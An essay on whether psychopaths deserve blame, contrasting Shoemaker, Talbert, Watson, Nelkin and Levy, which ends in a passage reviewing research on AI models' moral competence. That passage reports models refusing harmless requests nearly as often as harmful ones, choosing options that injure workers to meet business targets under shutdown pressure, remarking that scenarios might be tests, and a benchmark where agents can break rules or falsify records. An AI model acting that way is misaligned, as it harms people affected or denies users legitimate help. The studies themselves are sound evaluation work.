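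According to Shoemaker, this is not bad judgement, because how things strike us does not reliably follow from what we judge. He imagines a student, Dick, who grew up among people obsessed with ducks and can see the duck-rabbit drawing only as a duck. Dick may know that his grade depends on seeing the rabbit, but neither effort nor the thought of a good grade will make him see it.

Shoemaker's closest moral example involves a couple, Ayisha and Rahul. Ayisha comes home upset because her boss asked only the men at a meeting for their opinions. She wants Rahul to understand what that was like, but he tells her whom to email. When she explains that she does not want a solution, he imagines himself at the meeting, gets angry on her behalf, and still sees only a problem to fix. Rahul fails even though he tries to see what she is asking him to see, and he may still think her feelings matter.

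The philosopher Angela Smith would disagree. She argues that what we notice often reflects what we judge to be important. If you forget a friend's birthday, he may reasonably conclude that you care less about him than you say. Similarly, if the absorbed host had thought his neighbour's sleep mattered, he should have remembered her.

Shoemaker replies that Smith stretches "judgement" to cover everything that matters to a person. We often care about things in spite of our judgement, as when a mother still loves a son she knows is a serial killer. Shoemaker adds that people often make up reasons when they have to explain their attitudes. That may be true, but it shows only that their explanations are unreliable. The host's opinion of his neighbour could still affect what he notices, even if he could not say so. The first reply is stronger because it shows that something can matter to us without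 our judging that it should.

Smith also describes a passenger carrying two heavy bags of groceries on a crowded subway train. A morally sensitive person sees her as uncomfortable and in need of a seat. Shoemaker points out that a psychopath can see this too, and may find it funny. The psychopath lacks the response that would normally follow.

Shoemaker calls that response empathy, and it can take two forms. Both start with taking up another person's point of view and seeing her aims as worth pursuing, as she does. When you return to your own point of view, you may still see her interests as possible reasons for you, or you may share her feelings when things go well or badly for her. Psychopaths can work out what other people want and use that knowledge to exploit them, but they do not see those wants as mattering.

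Shoemaker says that people have "empathic control" when this process works normally. He distinguishes it from voluntary control, which governs actions, and evaluative control, which governs attitudes through our judgements. The absorbed host has empathic control but does not use it, so his neighbour may fittingly be angry. An exhausted nurse who has no sympathy left for her husband after a day with suffering patients may have an excuse. Shoemaker argues that if responsibility always requires control, we need this third kind to explain why we blame people like the absorbed host, but he does not insist that it always does.

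In Baxter's terms, the absorbed host is oblivious to his neighbour's sleep, while the landlord is impervious to his tenants' health. If Shoemaker is right about psychopaths, the prospect of the tenants ending up in hospital struck the landlord as a boring fact, like the width of a smudge on his car's windscreen. That would put him between the options in Finlay's dilemma, since he is aware of the fact but does not see it as a reason to act.

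The party example can't show that anyone is permanently in this condition, because all three hosts are capable of regard. But it does explain why the landlord's control over the valves would not settle whether he is accountable. Shoemaker thinks the daughter is angry about how the landlord regards her mother, and the landlord can't change that the way he can turn a valve.

### Whether anger at a psychopath has a point

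People also get angry with computers and the weather, which have no regard for anyone. *Cruel Jokes and Normative Competence* (Shoemaker, 2018) distinguishes this anger, which aims to remove an obstacle, from blaming anger, which aims to communicate. In the book, Shoemaker calls blaming anger agential anger. The daughter would feel the first kind towards a broken boiler and the blaming kind towards an ordinary greedy landlord. She would want the landlord to acknowledge what he had done by seeing it from her mother's point of view.

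A psychopathic landlord could understand that she is angry and even apologise convincingly, but he could not take up her mother's point of view in the way she demands. Shoemaker concludes that there is "no communicative point to blaming" psychopaths, so agential anger at them is unfitting. *The communication argument and the pluralist challenge* takes such arguments to claim that blame loses its point when it does not suit its aim.

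Talbert doubts that blaming anger always has this aim. He gives the examples of a mafioso, a torturer and a slave-owner who are all deeply committed to their way of life. Their victims may have almost no hope of getting through to them, but anger at them still seems appropriate. Shoemaker can reply that a hardened mafioso, unlike a psychopath, may have a "dormant capacity" for empathy. The mafioso could then meet the demand, however unlikely he is to do so.

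This reply works less well for the dead. Suppose the psychopathic landlord and an ordinary greedy one both closed their valves on Monday and died in a car crash on Tuesday. Neither can now acknowledge anyone's anger, but few people would say that the greedy landlord's death made it unfitting to be angry with him. Shoemaker could say that it remains fitting because the greedy landlord was capable of regard on Monday. But then the two men differ in what they could do when they acted, not in whether there is any point in communicating with them now. Shoemaker needs a further argument that someone incapable of regard for others cannot slight them.

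Talbert suggests that we can also feel a kind of anger simply because another intelligent being has treated us with unjustifiable cruelty, whether or not that being could understand our complaint. He thinks this anger is a form of moral blame. Shoemaker might say that it is only disdain, but disdain doesn't seem to explain all of the daughter's reaction. A stranger who reads about the case can disdain the landlord as much as she does, but she is also angry about what he did to her mother.

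In a later paper, *Moral torch fishing*, Shoemaker and Vargas (2019) argue that the function of blame is to signal the blamer's commitment to certain norms. Blame can serve this function even if the wrongdoer does not understand it. The daughter's neighbours could receive the signal even if the landlord ignored it. If Shoemaker and Vargas are right, blaming a psychopath need not be pointless, though it might still be unfitting.

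### What blame might achieve

In *On Blaming and Punishing Psychopaths*, Godman and Jefferson (2017) argue that there is a point to blaming psychopaths, though they consider it unsettled whether most psychopaths deserve blame. They suggest that blame could improve how psychopaths behave and reaffirm moral norms for everyone else.

Godman and Jefferson's strongest evidence that behaviour can improve comes from children and adolescents. Harsh and inconsistent parenting is strongly associated with psychopathy. Programmes that teach parents to show clear and consistent approval and disapproval have somewhat improved the moral and social behaviour of children with high psychopathy scores. They warn that treating such children as lost causes could make them behave worse. They also cite research suggesting that people are more motivated to behave well if they believe their efforts can make a difference.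 Holding someone responsible can be a way of telling him that he can change.

This is weak support for being angry with the landlord, who is an adult. Godman and Jefferson acknowledge that the results may hold only for some young people with psychopathic traits, and that the improvement may be mostly in behaviour rather than attitude. They also mention evidence that emotionally charged condemnation of a person can be counterproductive. They use "holding responsible" to mean telling someone that he has done wrong and making sure there are consequences, which the daughter could do without anger. Sinnott-Armstrong would excuse psychopaths, but he too is encouraged by behavioural programmes, particularly those of the psychologist Michael Caldwell. Treatment can therefore be worthwhile whether or not we blame the people who receive it.

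Their argument about norms applies even if the landlord never changes. When his neighbours condemn him, they also remind one another that nobody may treat tenants like this. Godman and Jefferson think this requires only a minimal kind of desert, and that some understanding of the norm and its rationale may be enough. The landlord probably meets that standard, since he can explain why people object to letting elderly tenants freeze. But if he could not have cared about his tenants, it seems unfair to condemn him for other people's benefit. Godman and Jefferson suggest that people could direct their disapproval mainly at what he did. That would be fairer to him, but it would reaffirm the norm without blaming him.

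Shoemaker could accept that blaming psychopaths does some good and still deny that anger at them is fitting. Laughing at your employer's joke may help your career, but that doesn't make the joke funny. Similarly, any good effects of the daughter's anger would give her a practical reason to express it, but they would not show that the landlord had slighted her mother in Shoemaker's sense.

Godman and Jefferson also argue from uncertainty. People who meet someone with psychopathic traits at school or work seldom know about his condition, and almost never know how much he could change. They think it is better in such cases to err on the side of holding him accountable, so that he stays within the moral community. This seems sensible for the landlord's neighbours, since there is little evidence that people with his diagnosis are generally unable to care about others. The argument cannot justify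 blaming the idealised psychopath, because he is defined as having this incapacity, so there is no uncertainty about it.

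## Whether ill will requires moral understanding

Philosophers disagree about whether a decision to disregard a known harm to others can express ill will when the person making it cannot understand what is wrong with it. Shoemaker thinks the psychopathic landlord is incapable of regard for other people, and so cannot slight anyone, any more than a tree can slight the owner of a car it falls on. But the landlord, unlike the tree, knew what would happen to his tenants and did not think it counted against saving the money.

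### Cruel, accountable, both or neither

Gary Watson took a middle position in 2011. He thinks psychopaths reflect on their actions in complex enough ways that their bad behaviour reveals something about their characters. He calls them "not just dangerous but cruel" (quoted in Talbert). But he does not think we can sensibly hold them accountable, because that would mean making moral demands of them, and he thinks they lack the capacity for mutual recognition that such demands presuppose. On his view, the tenant's daughter would be right to call the landlord callous but wrong to resent him. *Being Amoral*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a collection on psychopathy, applies a similar thought to punishment. Criminal law condemns offenders as well as penalising them, and condemning someone seems to require at least a chance that he will understand the condemnation.

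Attributionists hold that being cruel is enough to make someone accountable for that cruelty. Talbert holds this view, and Smith's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012) defends it against Shoemaker's division of responsibility into three kinds. Scanlon's *Morality and Responsibility* (2025) explains why it need not matter whether the landlord could help being the way he is.

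Scanlon complains that philosophers often assume, without argument, that we can blame people only for what they control. He instead picks a particular reaction to wrongdoing, such as changing one's relationship with the wrongdoer, and asks what would make it appropriate. Because the landlord cares so little about her, a tenant has reason to stop trusting him, avoid him on the stairs and refuse to do him favours. She would still have that reason if she learned that he was born that way. Scanlon concludes that blame does not require control. But he allows that some forms of blame may have stricter conditions, and he no longer sees any point in arguing about what blame really is. His argument therefore does not settle whether the daughter's resentment is appropriate.

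In 2015, Dana Nelkin denied that psychopaths are cruel or accountable, though she grants that they seem like paradigms of evil. In her view, they do not understand that someone else's interests could be a reason to do anything, except as a means to what they want themselves, and cruelty requires the capacity to understand this. In *Competence, Attributability, and Blame*, Jeanette Kennett also denies that psychopaths are accountable, and she argues that attributability is not a kind of responsibility at all.

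### A creature that weighs only flavour

Talbert bases his case for blaming the landlord on the landlord's ability to weigh reasons. The landlord has no grasp of moral standing, so he cannot judge that his tenants' moral standing is no reason to leave the heat on. But in Nelkin's example, a psychopath thinks that wanting a beer is a reason to rob a 7-11, and someone who can think that can also think, "Your pain is no reason for me not to act," even if he never says it to himself. An ordinary greedy landlord who closes the valves may judge that his tenants' health counts for something, but not enough. The psychopathic landlord's behaviour implies that it does not count at all, and Talbert thinks this is disrespectful enough to justify blame.

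Watson doubts such arguments because of an imaginary creature called Psychlops. The only practical judgements it can make are that something's flavour is a reason to eat it and that an act is worth doing if it leads to something tasty. If Psychlops ate you, its behaviour would imply that your death did not matter. Yet Watson thinks it is too simple to be malicious, however ferocious. Nelkin infers that failing to respect someone is different from disrespecting them. For example, it would make no sense for a swimmer to take offence at a shark's lack of respect.

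Watson thinks psychopaths differ from Psychlops because they live among us as colleagues, competitors and relatives, and respond to what other people say and do. They can endorse the pain they cause, and they can oppose what someone wants just because she wants it. Talbert agrees, adding that psychopaths, like the rest of us, weigh many kinds of reasons and act on them. Nelkin doubts that psychopaths can show any more ill will than Psychlops, because however sophisticated they are, they cannot see other people's interests as reasons.

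Some of what Watson says does not apply to the landlord, who took no pleasure in the cold and had nothing against his tenants. Only the landlord's sophistication remains, and it is not obvious why that alone should matter. If Psychlops learned to set traps and keep accounts, all for the sake of flavour, it would be more dangerous, but eating its victims would be no more insulting to them.

Now suppose Psychlops also had to learn what frightened people in order to trap them. If someone then begged for her life, it would know exactly what she was asking and dismiss it. That begins to look like contempt. The landlord is in the same position, since he knows what the cold will do and could tell a tenant who asked that it made no difference to him. This seems a better reason to distinguish him from the original Psychlops than the number of things he can plan.

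### Two people who injure you

Talbert imagines two people who knowingly injure you to get something they want. Neither has a good enough reason, and neither thinks much about whether the act is justified. One is an ordinary person who might have recognised what was wrong with it in the right circumstances, and the other is a psychopath who could not have. Both foresaw the same injury and acted from the same motives. Talbert does not think the ordinary person's unused ability to recognise the wrong can explain why resentment would be fitting towards her but not towards the psychopath.

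An unused ability sometimes affects blame. Suppose two people are eating lunch on a riverbank while a child drowns. Only one can swim, and neither gives the child a thought. Only the swimmer is to blame for not jumping in, but we would think badly of both for going on with their lunch. Being able to swim seems to affect what each person is to blame for, but not how little each cared.

This partly supports Talbert. But the psychopath is unable to care, and the example does not show that his indifference is as bad as that of someone who could have cared. Talbert accepts that the ordinary wrongdoer may be an especially appropriate target of resentment. He claims only that the psychopath is an appropriate target too.

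### Kindness and cruelty

Nelkin also argues by comparing cruelty with kindness. She describes a psychopath who is pleasant to have around and likes beer, cigarettes, car chases and watching other people enjoy themselves. He may enjoy watching them even more when he has cheered them up himself, but he does not see their interests as a reason to do anything. Nelkin thinks we would not call him kind, because a kind person does things for someone else's sake.

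By the same standard, Nelkin argues, a psychopath who enjoys causing pain is not cruel. To be cruel, he would have to make a further judgement, such as that his victim's moral standing was not a good enough reason to stop, and he cannot make such judgements. Kimberly Ferzan, who reviewed the paper for the online law journal Jotwell, found this Nelkin's most compelling argument.

Talbert replies that Nelkin has made the man seedier than he needs to be. The man could instead enjoy opera and poetry, and like giving people pleasures that are good for them in the long run. Kant denied that the actions of people who delight in spreading joy but do not act from duty had moral worth, but he still thought them amiable. Similarly, if a stranger helps you and says it was a pleasure, you may believe him and still be grateful.

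Talbert accepts that we want more than this from people who love us, but from a stranger it may be almost enough. Something like gratitude seems appropriate toward a pleasant psychopath, even if "kind" is not quite the right word for such a person. If kindness and cruelty are symmetrical, something like resentment is appropriate when a psychopath does harm.

There is reason to doubt the symmetry that Talbert grants for the sake of argument. Suppose an ordinary selfish man knows that heating his flat also warms the woman upstairs. She owes him no gratitude, because he did not do it for her. But if he runs a noisy pump all night and knows that it keeps her awake, she may well resent him, even though he did not do that because of her either. People usually deserve our gratitude only if they tried to benefit us, but they can deserve our resentment just for being willing to let us suffer. A psychopath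 could therefore be incapable of kindness and still capable of ill will.

Nelkin could answer that the woman resents the noise only because she assumes her neighbour could have taken her sleep into account. If so, the psychopath's excuse depends on that assumption, and the comparison with kindness adds nothing. In any case, "cruel" fits the landlord badly, since he has no interest in anyone's pain. "Callous" fits him better, and callousness has no obvious good counterpart in the way that cruelty has kindness.

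In case resentment itself does not fit a psychopath, Talbert proposes something *like* resentment, an emotion that feels almost the same but responds simply to a rational agent deliberately and unjustifiably setting himself against our interests. Whether this emotion is any fairer than resentment depends on what the person who feels it does or wants. If the daughter merely shuns the landlord and warns her friends about him, he can hardly complain, but if she wants him to suffer, people who thought it unfair to resent him will object to it for the same reason.

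### The slave-owner who cannot see

Watson's critics object to his separation of bad character from accountability with the example of an "incorrigible" slave-owner, who cannot appreciate the moral demands that enslaved people make of him. Watson would have to say that the slave-owner has a bad character but is not accountable for how he treats them. The critics reply that the people he enslaves will surely hold him accountable as well as think him a bad person.

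According to Jotwell's review, Nelkin agrees with Watson about the slave-owner. She thinks that if he truly cannot grasp the demand, he is not accountable for ignoring it. But his actions still reflect on his character because he has the capacity to appreciate moral demands, as he might show in his dealings with other slave-owners. She therefore thinks Watson's distinction applies to the slave-owner but not to the psychopath.

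Talbert's argument about the two people who injure you counts against her verdict on both men. The slave-owner foresees the pain a whipping will cause and judges that it is no reason to stop. His victims can object to that judgement whether or not he was capable of a better one.

The example may get some of its force from our doubts that such a man could exist. Real slave-owners heard abolitionists' arguments and often went to great trouble to justify themselves, which suggests that many could have understood that slavery was wrong. Readers who think they are blaming an incorrigible slave-owner may be picturing one who could have understood. Still, nobody would tell an enslaved woman that she must find out whether her owner could have understood before she may resent him. This may show only that her resentment is reasonable given what she knows, which Nelkin could accept.

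### Failing to notice and failing to care

Nelkin explains what the psychopath lacks by distinguishing insensitivity from indifference. An insensitive person does not recognize moral facts, such as the fact that someone's pain is a reason to stop hurting her, while an indifferent person recognizes them but does not care. Nelkin thinks that only indifference is a moral vice and that psychopaths are merely insensitive.

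The idealised landlord knows that his tenants will fall ill and that other people think this matters, but he does not see it as a reason for him to act. Nelkin would call that insensitivity. A real landlord diagnosed with psychopathy might have a little sympathy for his tenants, see their illness as a reason to leave the heat on, and disregard it. He would be indifferent in Nelkin's sense, and her argument would not excuse him.

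Talbert accepts that a psychopath differs starkly from someone who understands moral reasons and rejects them. But Nelkin wants to blame everyone who has the *capacity* to understand such reasons, and Talbert points out that many of these people do not use it. A manager might make a joke at a junior colleague's expense without realising that he will feel humiliated, though she could have worked it out. At that moment, she is no more aware of the reason against telling the joke than a psychopath would be, so she cannot have noticed it and not cared. If blame requires that kind of indifference, she is not blameworthy, and neither are many other ordinary people who do wrong without realising it.

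Nelkin suggests that a person like the manager "does not care to make the effort" to grasp the moral facts. Talbert replies that this describes two different people. A manager who deliberately avoids thinking about her colleague's feelings must already suspect that there is something to think about, so she has at least some moral awareness. Nelkin needs to explain why a manager who suspects nothing, and so has no moral awareness, is blameworthy.

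Some philosophers accept a conclusion close to the one Talbert warns of. Gideon Rosen argues that a wrongdoer is culpable only if she knows that she is doing wrong, or if her ignorance results from something she earlier did knowing it was wrong. He thinks we can rarely be confident that either is true, so we rarely have good grounds to blame anyone. FitzPatrick disagrees. He argues that people are also culpable for moral ignorance they could reasonably have been expected to avoid or correct, which would allow us to blame the manager.

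Mason (2015) proposes two kinds of blameworthiness instead. The ordinary kind applies to people who act against their own moral knowledge. "Objective" blameworthiness applies to people whose moral ignorance is a sign of bad will, but unfortunate formative circumstances can undermine this kind of blameworthiness. The manager might be objectively blameworthy if she never thinks about her junior colleagues' feelings. The landlord might be too, unless the childhood trauma and neglect that Baxter asks us to imagine undermine the charge.

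FitzPatrick's reply also suggests how Nelkin, who developed the fair-opportunity view of responsibility with Brink, could answer Talbert. The manager had a fair opportunity to notice what she was doing and the idealised psychopath did not, so it would be fair to blame her but not him. This answer is better than any argument about cruelty, but it gives up part of Nelkin's original claim. Even if the psychopath acted with ill will, he could be excused because blaming him would be unfair.

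Shoemaker argues for the competence requirement from people's responses to cruel jokes. What is funny depends partly on what is cruel. In one of his examples, the odd angle of a museum skeleton's skull looks comic until you read that a Nazi broke the victim's neck. Some people have psychological impairments that make such connections hard to see, and this seems to Shoemaker to protect them from criticism. He concludes that only morally competent people are open to moral criticism.

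An attributionist could agree about many of these people without excusing the landlord. Someone who misses the cruelty in a joke may not know he is hurting anyone and might be horrified to find out. The landlord expected to put two people in hospital and would not have been troubled to learn that he had.

### How much ill will an act can express

Levy argues that even people who base blame on the attitude an act expresses should blame psychopaths less, because psychopaths' acts lack the kind of content that justifies full blame. This argument does not depend on his view that psychopaths lack moral beliefs.

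Levy holds that an act's content depends on what the person intends and on the facts he is aware of and considers potentially relevant. Following Nomy Arpaly, he says that an act has most moral content when the person is responding to moral reasons, less when he is aware of such reasons but acts without regard to them, and least when he does not register them even as something to ignore. A landlord who leaves the valves open for his tenants' sake is at the top of this scale. One who worries about his tenants' lungs but closes the valves anyway is in the middle, and the psychopathic landlord is near the bottom.

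Levy illustrates such an act with an anthropologist who lives in a community whose moral rules she knows but does not accept. Suppose the community considers it wrong to whistle after dark, and the anthropologist sees nothing wrong with it. If she whistles one evening, she breaks a rule her hosts take seriously, but she does not defy anything she regards as a moral reason.

Levy points out that the comparison is imperfect but sets the differences aside. Unlike a psychopath, the anthropologist would see her hosts' distress as a reason not to whistle. She might also whistle deliberately to see how they react, whereas psychopaths seldom break moral rules just because they are moral rules. Psychopaths are notable for their willingness to hurt people as a means to something else, as the landlord did.

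Levy then imagines the psychopath in a community that is wrong about morality, where everyone is expected to help hunt down an escaped slave. The psychopath does not join in. His neighbours think he has done something terrible, but Levy says he "is to be excused", because he neither responded to nor ignored any genuine moral reason. When the same man breaks a rule that really is moral, he sees no more reason to obey it than he saw to obey the bad one. Levy concludes that his ignorance seems to excuse him in this case too.

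But refusing to hunt down an escaped slave needs no excuse, so the example shows at most that the psychopath deserves no credit for refusing, since he was not thinking of the fugitive. It does not follow that he deserves little blame when he hurts someone. The noisy pump example suggests that a person can deserve blame without aiming at anything bad, even if he must aim at something good to deserve credit. The two cases also differ because the psychopath foresees no harm to anyone when he stays out of the hunt, whereas the landlord foresaw that two people would end up in hospital.

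Levy allows that a psychopath may know he is causing distress and deliberately ignore it, but argues that he does not ignore it *as a moral reason*. To the landlord, his tenants' pneumonia is just another fact about them, like the colour of their curtains. An attributionist will say that this is what is wrong with the landlord's attitude. Treating someone's illness this way seems to express great disregard, and a scale that puts it near the bottom may be measuring the wrong thing. Levy acknowledges that he does not defend the claim that blame should depend partly on moral content. An attributionist could accept that claim and still reject his way of grading content.

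### Harming someone as a person

Levy's other argument relies on mental time travel, the ability to relive one's past and imagine oneself in the future. Your mother can tell you that you were once lost in a supermarket, but knowing this is different from remembering what it was like. Levy suggests that mental time travel helps people stick to long projects, because imagining success lets them feel some of the pleasure in advance.

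Levy also connects mental time travel with being a person. On the account he adopts, a person sees herself as lasting through time and has plans that shape her life. Killing or injuring her interferes with those plans, which is part of why it is worse than doing the same to most animals. Levy argues that someone who is bad at mental time travel will have trouble understanding this. He concludes that a psychopath can intend to cause his victim pain but cannot intend to harm her *as* a person, so his act has at most the moral content of harming an animal.

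The evidence that psychopaths have this deficit is suggestive but weak. Levy cites a prisoner who planned to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect but wasn't qualified for any of these jobs. Two studies found that psychopaths remember emotional material less well than other people. As Levy notes, though, their memory might be normal except that it lacks the boost strong feelings usually give. Another study linked feeling trapped in the present with callous and manipulative traits, but its participants were not diagnosed psychopaths.

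Levy also quotes one psychopath who said that a man he had murdered had "learned a hard lesson about life", and another who said he felt no worse about people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. Levy takes these remarks to show that psychopaths do not understand that other people have lives of their own. But someone who understood this and felt contempt for his victims could have said the same things.

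A referee for Levy's paper pointed out that a man who killed people under the delusion that they were bugs would be found insane. Levy thinks psychopaths should have the same defence to the extent that they see their situation as that man does. The landlord does not see his situation that way. He knows that his tenants sign leases, save for holidays and worry about their grandchildren, and he relies on some of this when he sets the rent.

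Levy suggests that the argument from mental time travel may apply only to lower-functioning psychopaths. Some psychopaths do well in business and seem able to carry out long-term plans, so they may deserve more blame. The landlord, who manages a block of flats, is probably among them. Levy thinks this limit may matter little in practice, because lower-functioning psychopaths are more likely to commit violent crimes. He also notes that psychopathy may be a matter of degree, in which case blame should vary with the severity of the deficits. He thinks his arguments might help to reduce some psychopaths' responsibility to zero.

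Even a landlord with no grasp of what it is to be a person would not escape blame on this argument alone. Much of the harm the cold did to his tenants was suffering, and animals can suffer too. A man who left two old dogs in a freezing flat to save on gas would deserve some blame. To excuse the landlord for the suffering, Levy has to return to his earlier claim that psychopaths do not grasp suffering as a moral reason.

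### What each view has to accept

Attributionists have to accept that someone can deserve resentment for an attitude he could neither help nor see anything wrong with. This is easier to accept if blame does not involve wanting people to suffer. Scanlon thinks it is never good in itself that someone suffers a loss, whatever he has done. Attributionists also have to say what separates the landlord from Psychlops. If understanding someone's pain and dismissing it is enough, any agent that could do so would be open to blame, however little else it had in common with us.

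Levy has to accept that people can deserve less blame because they are less sensitive to what matters. On his view, the landlord who worried about his tenants and closed the valves anyway would be more culpable than the one for whom their health was never a consideration. Many people would say the opposite, since the first landlord at least cared a little. Levy could reply that caring a little counts in the first landlord's favour, but knowingly overriding a moral reason counts more heavily against him.

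Watson must say that the landlord really was callous towards the daughter's mother, but that the daughter should not resent him for it. He explains this by saying that to resent someone is to make a demand that they must be able to understand. The ordinary greedy landlord who died in a car crash is therefore as much a problem for Watson as for Shoemaker, because resenting him still seems appropriate even though he can no longer understand any demand.

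Nelkin avoids the odd message to the daughter, because on her view the landlord's behaviour does not show a moral vice. But she has to say the same about a psychopath who tortures people for fun, and most of us would find it very hard to believe that he is not cruel. She could make her view more plausible by excusing him on grounds of fairness alone. She would then not need to deny that he is cruel, and her verdict on psychopaths would be much like Watson's.

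## What AI models grasp of morality and whether it guides them

Whichever of these views is right, an AI system's culpability will depend on how much of morality it grasps and whether that affects what it does. Researchers have put many of the psychologists' questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to write by predicting human text. They can also run experiments on models that nobody could run on prisoners. For example, a programmer can have a model manage patient records in a simulated hospital and test repeatedly whether it falsifies them, while no real hospital would let a psychopath manage its records for such a test.

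### Giving the approved answer

Most tests of models' moral abilities check whether the models reach the same verdicts as people. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. All but one asked models for moral verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgements with reference answers, usually from crowdworkers or experts. A high score on such a test shows knowledge about morality, which many psychopaths also have.

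Models knew a good deal about morality even a few years ago. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a research summary, OpenAI's GPT-4 did about as well as graduate students on a test based on Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning. Models differed in their verdicts, however, when researchers gave seven of them more than 10,000 personal disputes from an online forum where strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Llama 2 blamed the person who posted the dispute 79% of the time, while Claude Haiku cleared that person 87% of the time. The models' combined verdicts still came close to the human consensus.

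Those models are now old. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Lazar thinks current ones are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human.

One of Lazar's experiments resembles the test that Blair gave to psychopaths. Lazar and two colleagues asked models to help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, in cases where helping would harm nobody. They also included requests that a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both sorts at nearly the same high rate, much as Blair's adult patients had condemned almost everything. xAI's Grok was willing to help with many of both, much as his juvenile patients had permitted most things. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two apart.

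A GPT model that refuses every request may still be able to tell a just rule from an unjust one. Lazar attributes such refusals to the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text, not to a lack of ability. The model may refuse because that training rewarded refusals, much as Blair's patients may have answered as they did because they were trying to please.

### Moral performance and moral competence

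A model could also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. The philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities discuss this problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, 2026). They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026). When responsibility theorists use "moral competence", they also require the ability to act on those considerations.

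May and his colleagues argue that existing tests do not establish moral competence. Models' training data includes most of the standard test questions and commentary on the answers, so researchers need to write new questions. Models have also given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended. A good test would vary the details of a case to see which ones change the answer. For example, a model's judgement about turning off a tenant's heating should depend on whether she has a weak chest, but not on the day of the week. May does not think current systems are morally competent, though he allows that future ones might be.

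Daniel Kilov and colleagues, including Lazar, ran a version of this test in 2025. Models generally did better than non-expert humans on standard ethical vignettes, in which nearly every detail matters. In a second experiment, the researchers mixed the morally relevant facts in with irrelevant ones, and MINT Lab reports that several models then did significantly worse than humans. The standard vignettes may have made the task much easier for the models by leaving out irrelevant details.

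Lazar's group has since repeated the exercise with 1,000 new cases. Current models picked out much the same morally relevant facts whether or not the researchers added distracting material, which is good evidence that such material no longer confuses them. But the experiment compared each model's answers with its own answers to the same case without the distractions, so a model that consistently missed something important would still have looked robust. Lazar says the test may be too easy, although one very small model failed it.

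*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) grades the reasoning itself, using 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria written by experts. A model might earn points for noticing that a tenant cannot easily move out. On average, the models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. MINT Lab concluded that the models had learned to sound inoffensive without learning to reason well.

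That conclusion now looks too pessimistic. The best models scored 60% to 70% overall, but nobody knew what a human would have scored. Lazar and a colleague therefore asked models to write the criteria themselves, as the experts had done. Measured against the experts' criteria, the models' versions scored as high as 89%. Some of the models' earlier failures also turned out to come from ambiguities in what the experts had written. So the best models can list the considerations that bear on a case about as well as a trained philosopher, though a system that was very good at predicting what philosophers write could do this too.

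Forecasting helps less with coherence, which requires answers to many different questions to fit together. Lazar and two other colleagues took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, steadily increasing some good or bad feature. A statement about curing people of a disease, for instance, might range from ten people to ten million. They asked models to choose between each version and a series of unrelated statements. A model that prefers curing a thousand people to some alternative should also prefer curing a million to that alternative.

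The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a base model, which had only learned to predict text. When asked directly, the models put the versions in the expected order about 97% of the time, so they could identify the stronger reasons but did not always choose accordingly. Fischer and Ravizza require a coherent pattern of this kind for receptivity to reasons, and the models had it only in part. They were less coherent on subjects that their later training was less likely to have covered.

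An older study found a similar gap between models' answers about principles and their answers about cases. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered one questionnaire about abstract values, such as how much fairness matters, and another about particular wrongs. In humans, the first set of answers explained 17% to 38% of the variation in the second, compared with 1% to 10% in the models. The study's title raises the possibility that language models are "moral hypocrites", but hypocrisy involves acting against one's stated values, and the study measured only the models' answers.

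### Choosing a harm they recognise

Lazar acknowledges that his group has mostly studied whether models recognise and understand reasons, not whether they act on them. Snoswell and colleagues think that models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour, but only two of the papers in their survey let a model act in a changing situation.

In *ManagerBench*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) tested models in a situation close to the heating agent's. They told a model that it was managing a business, gave it a target, and made it choose between two options. In one case, the model ran a farm and could raise the crop yield only by a method that would injure some workers. The scenarios made the harmful choice tempting because the injuries were rare and hard to trace, competitors were already using the method, and the model might be shut down if it missed its target. In a parallel set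 of scenarios, the method damaged only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture.

Simhi and colleagues separately asked the models which option was more harmful to people. On their scale, 1 meant that the option serving the target was much more harmful, and 4 was neutral. Human raters averaged 2.1 when people were at risk. The table shows the results for six of the models.

| Model | Harm rating | Safe option when people were at risk | Target option when only objects were at risk |
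|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 1.1 | 7% | 98% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 1.5 | 21% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 44% | 97% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.5 | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-5 (low reasoning effort) | 1.7 | 89% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 96% | 13% |

The researchers concluded that models choose harm because they prioritise badly, not because they fail to perceive it. The extremes of the table support this conclusion. Qwen-3-8B rated the harmful options most severely of all the models, yet chose them most often. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the mildest ratings and almost always chose the safe option. In some written answers, models even acknowledged that the option they were choosing was harmful.

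However, the safest models are not clearly the ones that care most about people. Sonnet 4 also gave up its target in most of the cases where only furniture was at risk. It chose the damaging option about 9 percentage points less often when people were at risk instead, a small difference partly because its rate was already low. For GPT-4o, which harmed people more than half the time, the difference was about 41 points. Sonnet 4 might be averse to damage in general, while GPT-4o seems to have given people's interests some weight of their own, though often not enough to avoid harming them.

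When the researchers added an instruction to achieve the goal because nothing else mattered, GPT-4o chose the safe option only 9% of the time, and Gemini's rate fell from 56% to below 1%. The rates for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 fell much less.

The models chose between two options in hypothetical scenarios and may have treated them as an exercise, since they mentioned in some answers that the scenario might be a test. Simhi and colleagues also counted a refusal to choose as a failure, although most models refused or didn't follow the answer format in no more than 5% of cases.

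### Falsifying records to meet a target

In a more realistic test, the model has to find the harmful option itself. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave models control of a simulated computer system, a job to do, and ethical and legal rules to follow. In each of the 40 scenarios, the model could hit its target by breaking the rules. Each scenario had two versions, one that demanded the result and one that only made clear how much depended on it.

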